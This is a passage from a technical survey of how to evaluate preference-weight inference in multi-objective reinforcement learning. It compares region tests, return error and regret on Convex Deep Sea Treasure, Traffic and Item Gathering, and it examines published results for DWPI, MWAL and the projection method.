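Few realistic environments come with a known Pareto front, so an evaluator can try to compute a convex coverage set and then apply the region test to it. A standard method is optimistic linear support, which Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek describe in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination* (2015). They applied it to teams of agents choosing a joint action, but it works with any solver that finds the best policy for given weights.

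In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the search would first put all the weight on time, which leads to the treasure worth 1, and then all of it on treasure, which leads to the one worth 124. The utility lines of these two policies cross at a treasure weight of 6/47, or about 0.128, where both have a utility of −0.74. The solver runs at that corner weight and finds the treasure worth 86, which has a utility of 4 there. Its line creates two new corner weights, which the search tries next. When several corner weights are untried, the algorithm picks the one where a new policy could raise the utility most, given the best utilities already found at other weights.

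A corner weight is settled when the solver finds nothing better there, and the set is complete once every corner is settled. Between two neighbouring corners, the best utility found so far is a straight line. The true upper envelope can only bend upwards, so it cannot rise above a straight line that it meets at both ends. The search takes at most 19 solver runs, one for each of the ten treasures and nine to settle the corners, compared with 101 for the whole grid.

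The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of objectives. With two objectives, $m$ policies have at most $m-1$ corner weights between them, but with six, the number of vertices can grow as fast as the cube of $m$, and each vertex may need its own solver run. Roijers and colleagues note that the procedure they built on takes time exponential in what corresponds to the number of objectives, and they recommend their version for small and moderate numbers of objectives. The coverage set can also be large. In random coordination problems with five objectives, it grew from 65 return vectors on average with ten agents to 1,575 with thirty. Using a grid doesn't avoid the problem, because a 0.01 grid over six weights has about 97 million points.

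To save time, Roijers and colleagues' algorithm can stop once no remaining corner weight could improve utility by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives an algorithm for any number of objectives whose guarantee holds even if the solver is only approximate. But these guarantees cover only utility, so a set can be nearly perfect on utility and still miss a whole region.

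The treasure worth 58 shows what can go wrong. Leaving it out never costs a demonstrator more than 1/6 of a unit of utility, so a search with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 could miss it. The regions of the treasures worth 34 and 78 would then expand to fill the gap and meet at a weight of 1/12, or 0.083. An evaluator using these borders would make mistakes in both directions:

| True and inferred treasure weight | Treasures actually fetched | Verdict with the treasure worth 58 missing |
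|---|---|---|
| 0.075 and 0.080 | 34 and 58 | Correct |
| 0.080 and 0.090 | 58 and 58 | Wrong |

A badly trained solver can cause larger errors than early stopping. If the run at weight 6/47 failed to find the treasure worth 86 and returned one of the first two treasures again, the algorithm would treat that corner as solved and stop with only two of the ten policies. The region test would then treat treasure weights of 0.15 and 0.95 as equivalent.

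*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a later corner-weight method finds a complete coverage set in finitely many steps if its solver returns policies that are optimal or close enough to optimal. A solver that uses neural networks isn't guaranteed to do so. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which combines optimistic linear support with deep Q-networks, states that the true coverage set is unknown in reinforcement learning and that there is no upper bound on the approximation quality. Rerunning the solver at settled corners with different random seeds makes a missed policy less likely but can't rule one out.

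## Scoring when the Pareto front is unknown: running both policies and comparing returns

When the Pareto front is unknown, an evaluator has no weight regions to check an inference against. The evaluator can still run one agent on the true weights and another on the inferred weights, and compare their returns on each objective. Lu and colleagues recommended this in 2024 for environments such as Traffic (five objectives) and Item Gathering (six).

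Both environments come from *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Källström and Heintz, 2019). Källström and Heintz wanted users of training simulations to be able to adjust the characters' behaviour, for example to make an opponent less competitive, and were not studying preference inference. In each environment, they trained one weight-conditioned agent and showed that changing its weights changed its behaviour in recognisable ways.

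### Traffic

Traffic takes place on an eight-by-eight grid with an item in each of the two upper corners and a road in the centre. Cars drive up and down the road, with random starting positions, directions and speeds. The agent can walk on the road, although traffic rules forbid it. The episode ends when the agent has both items or after 50 steps. The agent has five objectives: it receives a reward of 1 for each item, and −1 for each step, each step on the road, each collision with a car and each bump into a wall or the edge of the grid.

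Källström and Heintz defined four behaviour patterns by their weights and simulated each for 10,000 episodes. The table shows the averages next to the weights that Lu and colleagues used as true weights in 2023, in the order steps, items, road, collisions, walls. Källström and Heintz's weights have nearly the same proportions, except that their Always Safe agent puts twice as much weight on staying off the road.

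| Pattern | True weights | Steps | Items | Steps on the road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 0.01, 0.45, 0.09, 0.44, 0.01 | 28.6 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Always Fast | 0.12, 0.62, 0.12, 0.13, 0.01 | 14.2 | 2.00 | 6.07 | 2.14 |
| Fast and Safe | 0.05, 0.47, 0.00, 0.47, 0.01 | 20.9 | 2.00 | 6.65 | 0.44 |
| Slow and Safe | 0.01, 0.49, 0.00, 0.49, 0.01 | 25.3 | 1.99 | 5.80 | 0.26 |

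The Always Safe agent walks all the way around the road. The Always Fast agent takes the shortest route between the items and collides with a car about twice per episode. The other two agents usually cross the middle of the road while dodging cars.

The mean squared error between the weights of Fast and Safe and those of Slow and Safe is only about 0.0005, although one agent finishes more than four steps sooner than the other. DWPI's inference for the Always Fast demonstrator had a larger error of about 0.0009, even though this was far below the projection method's 0.017. An inference with a low error can therefore be further from the true weights than the weights of a demonstrator who behaves differently.

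For Fast and Safe, DWPI inferred a weight of 0.03 on steps, halfway between the 0.05 of Fast and Safe and the 0.01 of Slow and Safe. Over all five weights, the mean squared error is 0.0002 against Fast and Safe and 0.0003 against Slow and Safe. An evaluator can't tell from these numbers which of the two an agent with the inferred weights would resemble, and has to run the agent to find out.

Large errors can be just as misleading. For the Always Fast demonstrator, MWAL put all the weight on steps, for a mean squared error of 0.24, nearly 280 times DWPI's. But an agent that cares only about steps must still collect both items to end the episode before step 50, so it should take the shortest route through the traffic, as the demonstrator does. MWAL inferred almost the same weights for the Always Safe demonstrator, and an agent trained with those weights would also go straight across the road.

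### Item Gathering

In Item Gathering, two agents collect items on an eight-by-eight grid, where three green, three red and two yellow items lie at random positions in the middle. One agent has fixed preferences and collects only red items. The other agent's preferences can vary over six objectives: steps, bumps into walls, the number of green, red and yellow items it collects, and the number of red items the fixed-preference agent collects. An episode lasts at most 30 steps and ends early once either agent has no preferred items left.

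The weights in the table come from Lu and colleagues' 2023 description of the environment and are listed in the order steps, walls, green, red, yellow, second agent's items. The averages again come from Källström and Heintz.

| Pattern | True weights | Steps | Green | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15, 0.30 | 17.5 | 2.89 | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| Cooperative | 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15, 0.30 | 13.6 | 2.99 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
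| Fair | 0.01, 0.05, 0.25, 0.19, 0.25, 0.25 | 13.7 | 2.99 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| Generous | 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.00, 0.30, 0.30 | 13.8 | 2.99 | 0.06 | 1.99 |

The Competitive and Cooperative agents have identical weights and differ only in a separate flag, which sets whether the second agent's success counts for or against them. Lu and colleagues added the flag to avoid the negative weight that the competitive agent originally had on the second agent's items. The weight error between these two demonstrators is therefore zero by any measure, but the competitive one collects about twice as many red items and takes nearly four more steps, because it chases the second agent.

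In the 2023 tests with optimal demonstrations, DWPI made its largest weight error on the Cooperative demonstrator. It inferred 0.07 for red items instead of 0.30 and nearly doubled the weights on green and yellow, for a mean squared error of 0.0145. The inferred weights look much more like a Generous agent's. But according to the table, a Generous agent differs from a Cooperative one by only 0.2 steps and about 0.6 red items per episode, so this is a real mistake but a smaller one than confusing the two patterns whose weights are identical.

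To run an agent on inferred weights here, an evaluator also has to set the flag. Copying it from the true preferences would hide a wrong sign, so the inference method should supply it. In 2024, Lu and colleagues dropped the flag and went back to a negative weight for the competitive agent. DWPI recovered the negative weight, but the projection method did not.

The true weights also need checking. Lu and colleagues' 2023 results table lists different true weights for the Fair and Generous demonstrators than their description of the environment does. The Generous demonstrator's weight on red items is 0 in the description and 0.11 in the results table. DWPI's mean squared error for this demonstrator is 0.0001 against the weights in the results table and 0.0017 against those in the description. The discrepancy would also affect a comparison of returns, since one of the two agents being compared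 has to act on the true weights.

### How to compare the returns

The evaluator needs the true weights $\mathbf{w}$, the inferred weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ and an environment to run agents in. The comparison then has six steps:

1. Find the best policy for the true weights, either by training an agent on them or by giving them to a weight-conditioned agent that is already trained.
2. Find the best policy for the inferred weights in the same way, with the same algorithm and the same amount of training.
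3. Run both policies under the same starting conditions for many episodes, and record the total reward on every objective.
4. Average these totals over the episodes to estimate the two return vectors, $\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}$ and $\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}$.
5. Divide each objective $n$ by a fixed number $s_n$, so that a difference of 1 is about equally large on every objective.
6. Compute the distance between the two scaled vectors.

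If the evaluator uses squared distance, the result is

$$D(\mathbf{w},\hat{\mathbf{w}})=\sum_{n=1}^{k}\left(\frac{V_n^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}-V_n^{\mathbf{w}}}{s_n}\right)^2$$

A weight-conditioned agent makes the first two steps much cheaper, because the evaluator can test any number of inferences without further training. Lu and colleagues did this in 2023, when they ran one trained agent for 100 episodes on each set of weights and compared the average utilities. In 2024, Lu and colleagues proposed comparing the returns themselves:

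$$\text{ACC}=\Big(\sum_{\tau_{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}}\mathbf{r}-\sum_{\tau_{\mathbf{w}}}\mathbf{r}\Big)^2$$

Here $\tau_{\mathbf{w}}$ is a demonstration generated with the weights $\mathbf{w}$, and each sum adds up the reward vectors along the demonstration. The name ACC is confusing because the article also uses it for the accuracy score in its region test, where 1 is perfect. "Return error" is a better name, since this formula measures an error and 0 is perfect.

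The formula doesn't specify how to combine the squared differences for the separate objectives. The simplest reading is to add them. Averaging them, as in a mean squared error, would divide every score in an environment by the same number, so the ranking of inferences wouldn't change. The formula also has no scaling, which matters more.

The unscaled return error agrees with the region test on the two pairs of treasure weights from Convex Deep Sea Treasure, and the evaluator can compute it without knowing where any region begins or ends. In Pair 1, the true weight of 0.75 and the inferred weight of 0.51 both lead to a return of (−19, 124), so the error is 0. In Pair 2, the true weight of 0.11 leads to (−7, 78) and the inferred weight of 0.12 leads to (−8, 86), so the error is $1^2+8^2=65$.

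Return error also measures how serious a mistake is, whereas the region test only classes an inferred weight as right or wrong. For a demonstrator with a true weight of 0.11, inferred weights of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.75 all fail the region test, but their return errors are 65, 200 and 2,260 respectively.

The comparison should use the best policy for the true weights, not the demonstration, because the demonstrator may have made mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator with a treasure weight of 0.4 wastes two moves on the way to the treasure worth 122, earning (−19, 122). A method infers 0.42, which is in the right region and leads to (−17, 122). This inference has an error of 4 when compared with the demonstration, but correctly has an error of 0 when compared with the best policy for the true weights. In the formula, $\tau_{\mathbf{w}}$ could be either one, but Lu and colleagues warn that comparing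 with a flawed demonstration can make a correct inference look wrong.

Researchers also use performance to judge preference inference when preferences change. In *Learning What Matters Now*, an agent keeps updating its beliefs about preference weights that vary with the situation. The paper reports that this agent performs better after a shift in objectives than agents that use fixed weights or a heuristic rule. Beating other methods is a weaker test than coming close to an agent that acts on the true weights, since all the methods could perform far worse than that agent.

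### Putting the objectives on a common scale

Without scaling, the objective with the largest numbers dominates the return error. In Traffic, that objective is the number of steps. The squared distance between the Always Fast agent and the Fast and Safe agent, calculated from the averages in the table, is 48.1. The difference in steps accounts for 44.9 of that, and the difference in collisions accounts for only 2.9, even though the Always Fast agent has nearly five times as many collisions.

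This can reverse the ranking of two inferences. For a Fast and Safe demonstrator, one method's inferred weights might lead to one extra collision per episode, and another's to two extra steps. The unscaled return errors are 1 and 4, so the method that causes the collision looks better. However, the demonstrator's original weights penalize each collision by 50 and each step by 5, so the extra collision lowers the weighted return by 50, while the two extra steps lower it by only 10.

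One remedy is to divide each objective by its range across a set of reference policies. Across the four Traffic patterns, the ranges are 14.4 for steps, 6.63 for steps on the road and 2.14 for collisions. After this scaling, the extra collision gives an error of 0.22 and the two extra steps give 0.02, so the errors are ranked as the demonstrator would rank them. The squared distance between Always Fast and Fast and Safe becomes 0.86, of which collisions contribute 0.63.

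The range fails as a scale when the reference policies hardly differ on an objective. All four patterns collect nearly every item, with averages from 1.99 to 2.00. Dividing by this range of 0.01 would make an agent that missed one item in every hundred episodes seem as far from the demonstrator on that objective as Always Safe is from Always Fast on steps. A sensible scale here is 2, the number of items available.

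Choosing scales takes judgement, so it is best to fix them before seeing any results and to publish the unscaled return vectors so that others can recompute the errors with different scales. An error of zero stays zero under any scales, but the order of the other inferences can change. Scaling by range treats the full range of each objective as equally important, even if the demonstrator barely cares about one of them. Regret avoids this by using the true weights to value each difference.

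The evaluator should also record the return on every objective. Källström and Heintz did not report how many red items the second agent collected in Item Gathering. The Competitive and Cooperative agents have opposite preferences on that objective, so a return error calculated without it could miss much of the difference between them.

### How close the returns have to be

Sometimes an evaluator wants a verdict of right or wrong as well as a distance. Lu and colleagues provide one through what they call policy equivalence. Two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are equivalent under a measure $d$ if

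$$d\big(\{\tau_i\}^{\pi_1},\{\tau_i\}^{\pi_2}\big)=0$$

where $\{\tau_i\}^{\pi}$ is a set of demonstrations from the policy $\pi$. The measure can be anything that captures how much two sets of demonstrations differ, such as the mean squared error between their total rewards. An inference then counts as correct if it leads to a policy equivalent to the one for the true weights. If $d$ compares total rewards, two different shortest routes to the same treasure are equivalent.

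Exact equality is too strict for flawed demonstrations. It is also too strict for random environments, where even a single policy rarely gets the same average twice. Lu and colleagues therefore relax the condition to $\delta$-equivalence, which allows a difference up to a tolerance $\delta$:

$$d\big(\{\tau_i\}^{\pi_1},\{\tau_i\}^{\pi_2}\big)\le\delta$$

They say that $\delta$ has to be small enough to distinguish policies from different weight regions, but large enough to allow for small mistakes by the demonstrator. A $\delta$ that meets both conditions doesn't always exist, even in Convex Deep Sea Treasure.

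The two closest optimal outcomes there are (−17, 122) and (−19, 124). They differ by 2 on each objective, so the straight-line distance between them, the square root of the squared return error, is 2.83. With any larger tolerance, the evaluator would treat them as the same. If a demonstrator heads for the treasure worth 122 but wastes two moves, as some demonstrators in the 2023 tests did, the return is (−19, 122), which is 2 away from both optimal outcomes. The evaluator then rejects the right answer if $\delta$ is below 2, and otherwise accepts a wrong answer along with the right one.

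The units matter here too, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Demonstration | Distance from the right outcome | Distance from the nearest wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure worth 122, one wasted move | 1 | 2.24 |
| Treasure worth 122, two wasted moves | 2 | 2 |
| Treasure worth 78, one wasted move | 1 | 8 |
| Treasure worth 78, one wasted move, treasure counted in tens | 1 | 0.8 |

When treasure is counted in tens, a demonstration that wastes one move on the way to the treasure worth 78 is closer to the outcome for the treasure worth 86 than to the outcome for the treasure it reached. The demonstrator behaves the same way in both rows, but no tolerance gives the correct result in the last row.

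Comparing the best policies for the true and inferred weights, without the demonstration, avoids this particular problem. Both returns are then optimal outcomes, and any tolerance below 2.83 in the original units is small enough to tell all ten optimal outcomes apart. The tolerance only has to allow for chance and imperfect training.

When the front is unknown, though, the evaluator doesn't know how far apart the optimal outcomes are. The known behaviour patterns give some guidance. In Traffic, the two closest are "Fast and Safe" and "Slow and Safe", at an unscaled distance of 4.5, so $\delta$ should be smaller than that. But even a value below 4.5 could be far too large, because there may be any number of unexamined optimal policies between these two.

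The gaps can also differ greatly within one environment. On the objectives that Källström and Heintz report for Item Gathering, the Competitive and Cooperative agents are 4.0 apart, while Fair and Generous are only 0.17 apart. A tolerance that suits Competitive and Cooperative would fail to distinguish Fair from Generous. A tolerance below 0.17 would be hard to use because, with 100 episodes per policy, chance alone would often produce a larger difference.

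For these reasons, the return error is usually more informative than a verdict based on $\delta$. Readers can judge its size more easily if the evaluator compares it with the distances between known behaviour patterns. In Traffic, an unscaled distance of 1 from the Fast and Safe agent would be less than a quarter of the distance to the Slow and Safe agent, which suggests that the inference has found the right pattern.

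### Published results for Traffic and Item Gathering

In 2023, Lu and colleagues compared DWPI with the projection method and MWAL on the eight demonstrators above. They measured KL divergence and mean squared error on the weights, and the absolute difference between the utilities obtained with the true and inferred weights. The table shows how much lower DWPI's error was.

| Environment and measure | Than projection method, optimal demonstrations | Than projection method, sub-optimal demonstrations | Than MWAL, optimal demonstrations | Than MWAL, sub-optimal demonstrations |
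|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, KL divergence | 90.8% | 89.55% | 99.56% | 99.53% |
| Traffic, mean squared error | 97.7% | 94.13% | 99.8% | 99.83% |
| Traffic, utility | 60.56% | 71.87% | 98.93% | 90.60% |
| Item Gathering, KL divergence | 98.01% | 96.89% | 99.13% | 99.25% |
| Item Gathering, mean squared error | 85.91% | 83.81% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Item Gathering, utility | 90.67% | 99.85% | 82.62% | 94.50% |

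DWPI performs best in every comparison, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the measure. In Traffic with optimal demonstrations, its error is 97.7% lower than the projection method's on weights but only 60.56% lower on utility. The projection method's poor weights evidently harmed the agent's behaviour less than one would expect from the weight error. In Item Gathering with sub-optimal demonstrations, DWPI's advantage over the projection method is instead greater on utility than on weights.

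These percentages appear to be averages of four separate percentages, one per demonstrator. The published weights make it possible to check this for mean squared error. In Item Gathering with optimal demonstrations, DWPI's error is lower than the projection method's by 99.8%, 51.7%, 92.8% and 97.7% for the four demonstrators. The average is 85.5%, close to the published 85.91%. Comparing the two methods' average errors instead gives a reduction of only 72%, because DWPI's one large error, on the Cooperative demonstrator, then has much more weight.

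The percentages therefore can't show how the two older methods compare with each other. In Item Gathering, MWAL's average squared error is about fourteen times the projection method's when calculated from the published weights, but the percentages suggest seven times. There are no published utility values to check against, so MWAL's apparent lead in utility may not be real.

The utility figures for Traffic are also puzzling. If they are averages of the same kind, the 98.93% average over four demonstrators means that DWPI's error was at least 95.7% lower than MWAL's for every one of them, including Always Fast. But MWAL put all the weight for that demonstrator on steps, which should lead to nearly the right behaviour and so to a small utility error. Lu and colleagues may have calculated the second utility with the inferred weights instead of the true ones. Identical behaviour would then appear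 to have a large error, because an agent that crosses in 14 steps has a utility of about −14 if only steps count, but about −1.5 with the demonstrator's true weights. Or the trained agent may have behaved badly when given such extreme weights. The paper does not report the return vectors, which would have shown the cause.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues used the same eight behaviour patterns with an even mix of optimal and sub-optimal demonstrations. This time they made the demonstrator sometimes take its second- or third-best action, instead of simply adding wasted steps. They reported how far DWPI's "inference error" fell below that of the other methods:

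| Environment | Lower than the projection method by | Lower than MWAL by |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 94.91% | 98.12% |
| Item Gathering | 75.24% | 75% |

The inference error is probably the return error. Lu and colleagues introduce the return formula for environments with an unknown front, then say they used inference error in these two environments because the fronts there are unknown. But they never explicitly say the two errors are the same, and they discuss the results only in terms of how well the inferred weights match the true ones. They also don't say whether they scaled the objectives. If they didn't, the Traffic figures may largely reflect differences in the number of steps.

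If the errors are squared, as in the formula, the percentages also make the advantage look larger than it would as a plain distance, because cutting a squared error by 75% cuts the distance by only half. DWPI's lead in Item Gathering would then be substantial but not overwhelming.

Both older methods did worst on the Always Fast demonstrator, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the traffic. An agent that walks among the cars has a different number of collisions each time, so its total rewards are a noisy guide to its preferences. MWAL did well on the Always Safe demonstrator, who stays away from the cars. In 2023, however, given optimal demonstrations of the same pattern, it had put 0.99 of the weight on steps. How the experimenters set up the baselines evidently affects their scores a good deal, and therefore the size of DWPI's lead.

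Lu and colleagues also tested, using five random seeds, whether DWPI infers preferences better from counts of the positions the demonstrator visited than from total rewards. In Traffic, the counts gave more accurate inferences, although with slightly more variation, and one run with total rewards was far off. In Item Gathering, the two did about equally well. The article's closing discussion contradicts these results by stating that total rewards worked better in all three environments. The Traffic result is plausible because a demonstrator's route depends less on luck than its collisions do. Comparing returns in Traffic also requires averaging out this luck for both policies.

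## Choosing between return error and regret

Return error counts every difference between what two policies earn, including differences the demonstrator doesn't care about. Regret counts only what the demonstrator loses. To calculate it, the evaluator takes the utility of the best policy for the true weights and subtracts the utility of the policy for the inferred weights, using the true weights both times:

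$$\text{Reg}(\mathbf{w},\hat{\mathbf{w}})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}$$

This is absolute regret, which can't be negative if the first policy is the best one for the true weights. It uses the same two return vectors as return error, so one set of runs is enough to compute both.

Two inferences with the same weight error can differ in regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe a robot that drives to a goal at constant speed for a user who cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. One inference puts a weight of 0.4 on path length and 0.6 on smoothness, and another puts 0.6 on path length and 0.4 on smoothness. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01 and a cosine alignment of 0.98. But the regret, which is the utility the user loses, is 0.08 for the first and 0.52 for the second.

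### Four inferences in Convex Deep Sea Treasure

Return error and regret can also disagree with each other. The table adds two new pairs of treasure weights to the two compared earlier.

| | True and inferred treasure weight | Treasures fetched | Gap between the weights | Squared return error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.75 and 0.51 | 124 and 124 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.11 and 0.12 | 78 and 86 | 0.01 | 65 | 0.01 |
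| Pair 3 | 0.05 and 0.06 | 1 and 34 | 0.01 | 1,093 | 0.25 |
| Pair 4 | 1.00 and 0.42 | 124 and 122 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 |

By return error, Pair 3 is far worse than Pair 4. By regret, Pair 4 is eight times worse than Pair 3.

In Pair 3, the submarine travels two moves further than the demonstrator would like and brings back 33 more units of treasure. The returns are very different, but the demonstrator gains 0.05 × 33 = 1.65 from the extra treasure and loses 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 from the extra moves, so the net loss is only 0.25. In Pair 4, the submarine saves two moves and gives up two units of treasure. This demonstrator cares only about treasure, so the saved moves don't offset the lost treasure, and the loss is 2.

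Putting the objectives on a common scale doesn't remove the disagreement. If the evaluator divides each objective by its range over the ten optimal outcomes, the return error is 0.084 for Pair 3 and 0.013 for Pair 4.

### Relative and normalised regret

It is less clear that Pair 4 is the worse inference for the person concerned. That demonstrator could have had a utility of 124 and got 122, which is a loss of under 2%. Relative regret expresses the loss as a share of the best achievable utility:

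$$\text{Reg}_{\text{rel}}=1-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}}$$

The formula works when utilities are positive, but in Pair 3 they are negative, at −0.90 for the right treasure and −1.15 for the wrong one. The ratio is then 1.28 and the relative regret is −0.28, which would mean the demonstrator gained from the mistake. Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the ratio in such cases, which gives a relative regret of 0.22.

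Inverting the ratio doesn't help when one utility is positive and the other negative, or when the best utility is close to zero. Suppose a demonstrator has a treasure weight of 0.08 and a method infers 0.075. The best treasure has a utility of 0.04, and the one the submarine fetches has a utility of −0.04. The absolute regret is only 0.08, but the relative regret is 2. For a demonstrator with a weight of 0.0794, whose best utility is even closer to zero, the same inference gives a relative regret of about 29.

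Relative regret also depends on where the designer of the environment sets zero on the reward scale. A fixed bonus for reaching any treasure would change relative regret without changing which treasure anyone prefers.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora say that utilities of mixed sign need a normalisation. A simple one is to choose a fixed set of reference policies $\pi_i$ that includes the best one, and divide the regret by the gap between the best and worst utilities in that set:

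$$\text{Reg}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\min_i \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_i}}$$

A normalised regret of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the inference is as bad for the demonstrator as the worst reference policy. The gap between the best and worst reference policies is zero only if the demonstrator is indifferent between all of them. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the ten optimal outcomes are a sensible reference set. Including a submarine that wanders for 1,000 moves without finding anything would make almost any inference look good. For Pair 3, it would reduce the normalised regret from 0.023 to 0.0003.

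| | Best utility | Utility obtained | Absolute regret | Relative regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 88.25 | 88.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Pair 3 | −0.90 | −1.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 (ratio inverted) | 0.023 |
| Pair 4 | 124 | 122 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Relative and normalised regret both rank Pair 3 as worse than Pair 4, as return error does. So return error and regret disagree about these two pairs only when regret is absolute.

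The order of Pairs 3 and 4 by absolute regret also depends on the units. Because preference weights must sum to one, changing the units rescales different demonstrators' utilities by different factors. With treasure counted in hundreds, the absolute regret is 0.042 for Pair 3 and 0.020 for Pair 4, so the order reverses. Normalised regret stays the same, so it is safer for comparing or averaging over demonstrators with different weights.

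When all the inferences concern one demonstrator and the ratio is valid, every variant ranks them in the same order, but return error can rank them differently. For example, a demonstrator with a treasure weight of 0.3 prefers the treasure worth 116, and one method might infer a weight of 0.19 while another infers 0.35.

| Inferred treasure weight | Treasure fetched | Squared return error | Return error after scaling by range | Regret |
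|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 112 | 17 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 122 | 45 | 0.030 | 0.3 |

The first inference leads to behaviour closer to the demonstrator's own, but the second serves the demonstrator better. Under the first, the agent fetches the treasure of 112 units. Compared with the demonstrator's choice, this saves one move, worth 0.7 to the demonstrator, but loses four units of treasure, worth 1.2, for a net loss of 0.5. Under the second, the agent fetches the treasure of 122 units, which takes three more moves, worth 2.1, but gains six units of treasure, worth 1.8, for a net loss of 0.3.

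### An upper limit on regret

Regret has an upper limit that depends on how far apart the weights are and how far apart the returns are. The derivation takes two steps. The policy for the inferred weights is the best one for those weights, so with those weights it has at least as much utility as the policy for the true weights:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\big(\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}\big)\le 0$$

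Subtracting a quantity that is zero or negative from the regret can only increase it or leave it unchanged. Therefore

$$\text{Reg}(\mathbf{w},\hat{\mathbf{w}})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}\big)\le(\mathbf{w}-\hat{\mathbf{w}})\cdot\big(\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}\big)$$

The regret is at most the inner product of the difference in weights and the difference in returns. In Pair 2, the inferred weight on time is 0.01 too low and the weight on treasure is 0.01 too high. The correct treasure takes one fewer move and is worth eight units less than the one chosen under the inferred weights. The limit is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.09, and the actual regret is 0.01. For Pair 3 the limit is 0.35 and the regret is 0.25, and for Pair 4 they are 2.32 and 2.

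The gap between the limit and the regret is what a person with the inferred weights would lose by following the policy for the true weights. In Pair 2, someone with a treasure weight of 0.12 would lose 0.08 by fetching the treasure worth 78.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths:

$$\text{Reg}(\mathbf{w},\hat{\mathbf{w}})\le\lVert\mathbf{w}-\hat{\mathbf{w}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}\rVert$$

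If the returns are identical, regret is zero however wrong the weights are, as in Pair 1. If the weights are nearly right, regret is small unless the returns are very far apart. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the two optimal outcomes furthest apart differ by 18 moves and 123 units of treasure, so the regret from an error of 0.01 in the treasure weight is at most 0.01 × (18 + 123) = 1.41. Returns can differ much more in other environments, which is why Wilde and Alonso-Mora can prove that no level of alignment short of perfect limits the loss across all environments.

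The actual loss can be anywhere below the limit, so the limit doesn't make weight error a good substitute for regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how closely the two are related for a mobile robot, a simulated car and a robot arm that serves drinks. They drew 100 random weight vectors, picked some to be the users' true weights, and treated all 100 as possible inferences. They then correlated cosine alignment with relative reward, which is the ratio in the formula for relative regret.

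Across 1,000 combinations of user and task for each robot, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45, but individual values ranged from −0.39 to 0.97. For some users, almost any inference with an alignment above 0.5 produced nearly the best reward, while for others an alignment of about 0.95 produced less than a quarter of the best reward on a normalised scale.

### Near misses across a corner weight

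When an inference is off by just one treasure, there is an exact formula for the regret. Let $w$ be the true treasure weight and $w^*$ the corner weight between the two treasures, which differ by $\Delta T$ moves and $\Delta R$ units of treasure. The two utility lines cross at $w^*$, and their slopes differ by $\Delta T+\Delta R$, so

$$\text{Reg}=|w-w^*|\,(\Delta T+\Delta R)$$

For Pair 2, the true weight of 0.11 is 0.0011 below the corner weight of 1/9, so the regret is 0.0011 × 9 = 0.01. The regret is 0.0071 × 35 = 0.25 for Pair 3 and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for Pair 4.

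The inferred weight does not appear in the formula, so its exact position within the neighbouring region makes no difference. The result depends on how far the true weight is from the border, because a demonstrator whose weight is close to a corner weight is almost indifferent between the two treasures.

Unlike regret, return error is always 65 for a demonstrator who wants the treasure worth 78 and gets the one worth 86. Changing the true weight from 0.11 to 0.111 would reduce the regret from 0.01 to 0.001 but leave the return error unchanged.

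This qualifies the earlier argument that an inference like the one in Pair 2 is wrong. The inference is wrong as a description of behaviour, because the submarine goes to a different treasure, but it is an almost perfect guide to acting on the demonstrator's behalf. Lu and colleagues are right that a small error in the weights can change the policy abruptly, but the user loses little in a given environment unless the returns of the two policies are very far apart.

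A failed region test or a large return error is therefore evidence that the agent would act differently, but isn't by itself evidence that it would serve the person badly. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, confusing a treasure with the next one along lowers anyone's utility by at most 2 units, while the worst possible inference lowers it by 123. This qualification doesn't affect Pair 1, where return error and regret are both zero.

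Some reinforcement learning algorithms already treat policies that tie at a corner weight as equally good. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train one agent for all preference weights. They measure the distance between two sets of predicted returns as the largest difference in utility over all situations, actions and weights. Either of the tied policies satisfies their definition of optimal, even though the return vectors differ.

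### Using the true weights for both policies

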